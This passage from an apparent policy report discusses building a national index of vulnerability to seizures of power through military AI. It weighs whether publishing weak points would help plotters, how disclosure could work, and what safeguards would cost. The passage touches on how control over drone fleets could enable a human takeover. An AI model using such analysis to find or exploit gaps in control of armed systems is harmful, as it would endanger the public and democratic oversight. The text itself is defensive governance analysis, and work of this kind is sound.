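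Their explanation of the Doing Business ranking's influence depends on a credible publisher, a simple and widely reported ranking, and governments that knew which rules to change and cared what investors and voters would think. Doing Business received 65% of the media mentions of eight competing business indices, and a new index of vulnerability to power seizures could not expect similar coverage. A president who wants more power also has little reason to fix the weaknesses that would help him, so the index is more likely to work through legislators, opposition parties and foreign governments that buy or supply military AI.

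### Helping a plotter or excusing a purge

A ranking of weak points could help somebody exploit them. The usual reply is that most plotters are insiders who already know the weak points. A president knows whether he can command the drones alone, and a general knows which units guard the capital. The legislature may know neither of these things, so publication could help defenders more than plotters.

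Publishing the index could give AI company leaders and foreign governments information they lack. An executive whose company supplies 40 armies may not know which of those countries have no independent force near the capital, and the index would list them. Combining public facts also adds danger. Each contract may be public, but a table showing which office can update every drone in the country is closer to a plan for seizing power. The builder should therefore publish the component scores but withhold the locations of forces, the names of people with special access and the exact weaknesses of control layers.

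Software researchers often tell a company about a flaw privately before they publish it. With a country's vulnerabilities, the president may be the threat, so a private warning about presidential control of drones should also go to the legislature's defence committee or the national audit office. Where the president controls those too, a private warning may achieve nothing, and publishing a general description is probably better.

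An incumbent could also use a high score as an excuse to concentrate power. Corvia scores 80 for the exposure of its security forces. Its president could cite that score, dismiss independent-minded generals and move all military AI into his own office, claiming to protect the country from a coup. A foreign organisation's score could make such a purge look more respectable, although leaders don't need an index to justify one, as Turkey's mass dismissals after the failed coup of 2016 show.

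Separate results for each perpetrator are the best protection against this. In the earlier example, a surveillance system made a coup by Corvia's officers less likely to succeed and a seizure of power by its president more likely to succeed. If the builder publishes both results, the president's opponents can cite the same index in reply. The builder should also recommend specific remedies that don't give anyone more power, such as requiring two independent authorities to approve the use of armed systems in the capital. If people make misleading claims about the scores, the builder should correct them quickly and in the country's own languages.

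### What protection would cost

The costs below are rough judgements for an index of 150 countries:

| Design | Cost | Main benefit | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bands instead of ranks | Very low | Small changes to the data rarely matter | Countries near a boundary still have a reason to push |
| Anonymous coders | Low | Governments can't easily threaten or reward them | Outsiders can't check their expertise or bias |
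| Withholding some items | Low to moderate | Gives plotters less detail | Critics can't fully reproduce the scores |
| Independent funding | Moderate | Donors can't demand a better score | Rules out many likely donors |
| Confidential country reports | Moderate | Can describe weaknesses too dangerous to publish | Create no public pressure and may reach the plotter |
| Indicators of practice | High | Reforms on paper earn little | Hard to collect on secretive armies |

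Wide bands are the obvious first safeguard. A change of less than one point moved China up seven places, but it would change China's band only if the score were very close to a boundary. Keeping coders anonymous is also easy, although it protects them from governments and not from their own managers. Machen and colleagues recommend written procedures, independent audits and keeping rankings within the team until the report is final. They also suggest letting outside researchers check the underlying data. This would conflict with withholding sensitive items, but a few auditors could examine the complete data under a confidentiality agreement.

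The index's builder should refuse money from AI companies as well as governments, because AI company leaders are among those who might seize power. It should also never sell advice to a country it scores. Confidential reports to governments should be free, because a government that pays for one may expect a better score the next year.

Indicators of practice would use most of the budget. B-READY surveyed about 570 firms per economy, and surveying as many people in each of 150 countries would require roughly 86,000 respondents. Few soldiers could answer honestly about their commanders. The builder could instead spend the money on checking a few important claims, such as whether an audit office that asks for the logs of an armed AI system receives them. Until somebody has checked whether a new law is followed, it should appear in the country's profile without improving its score.
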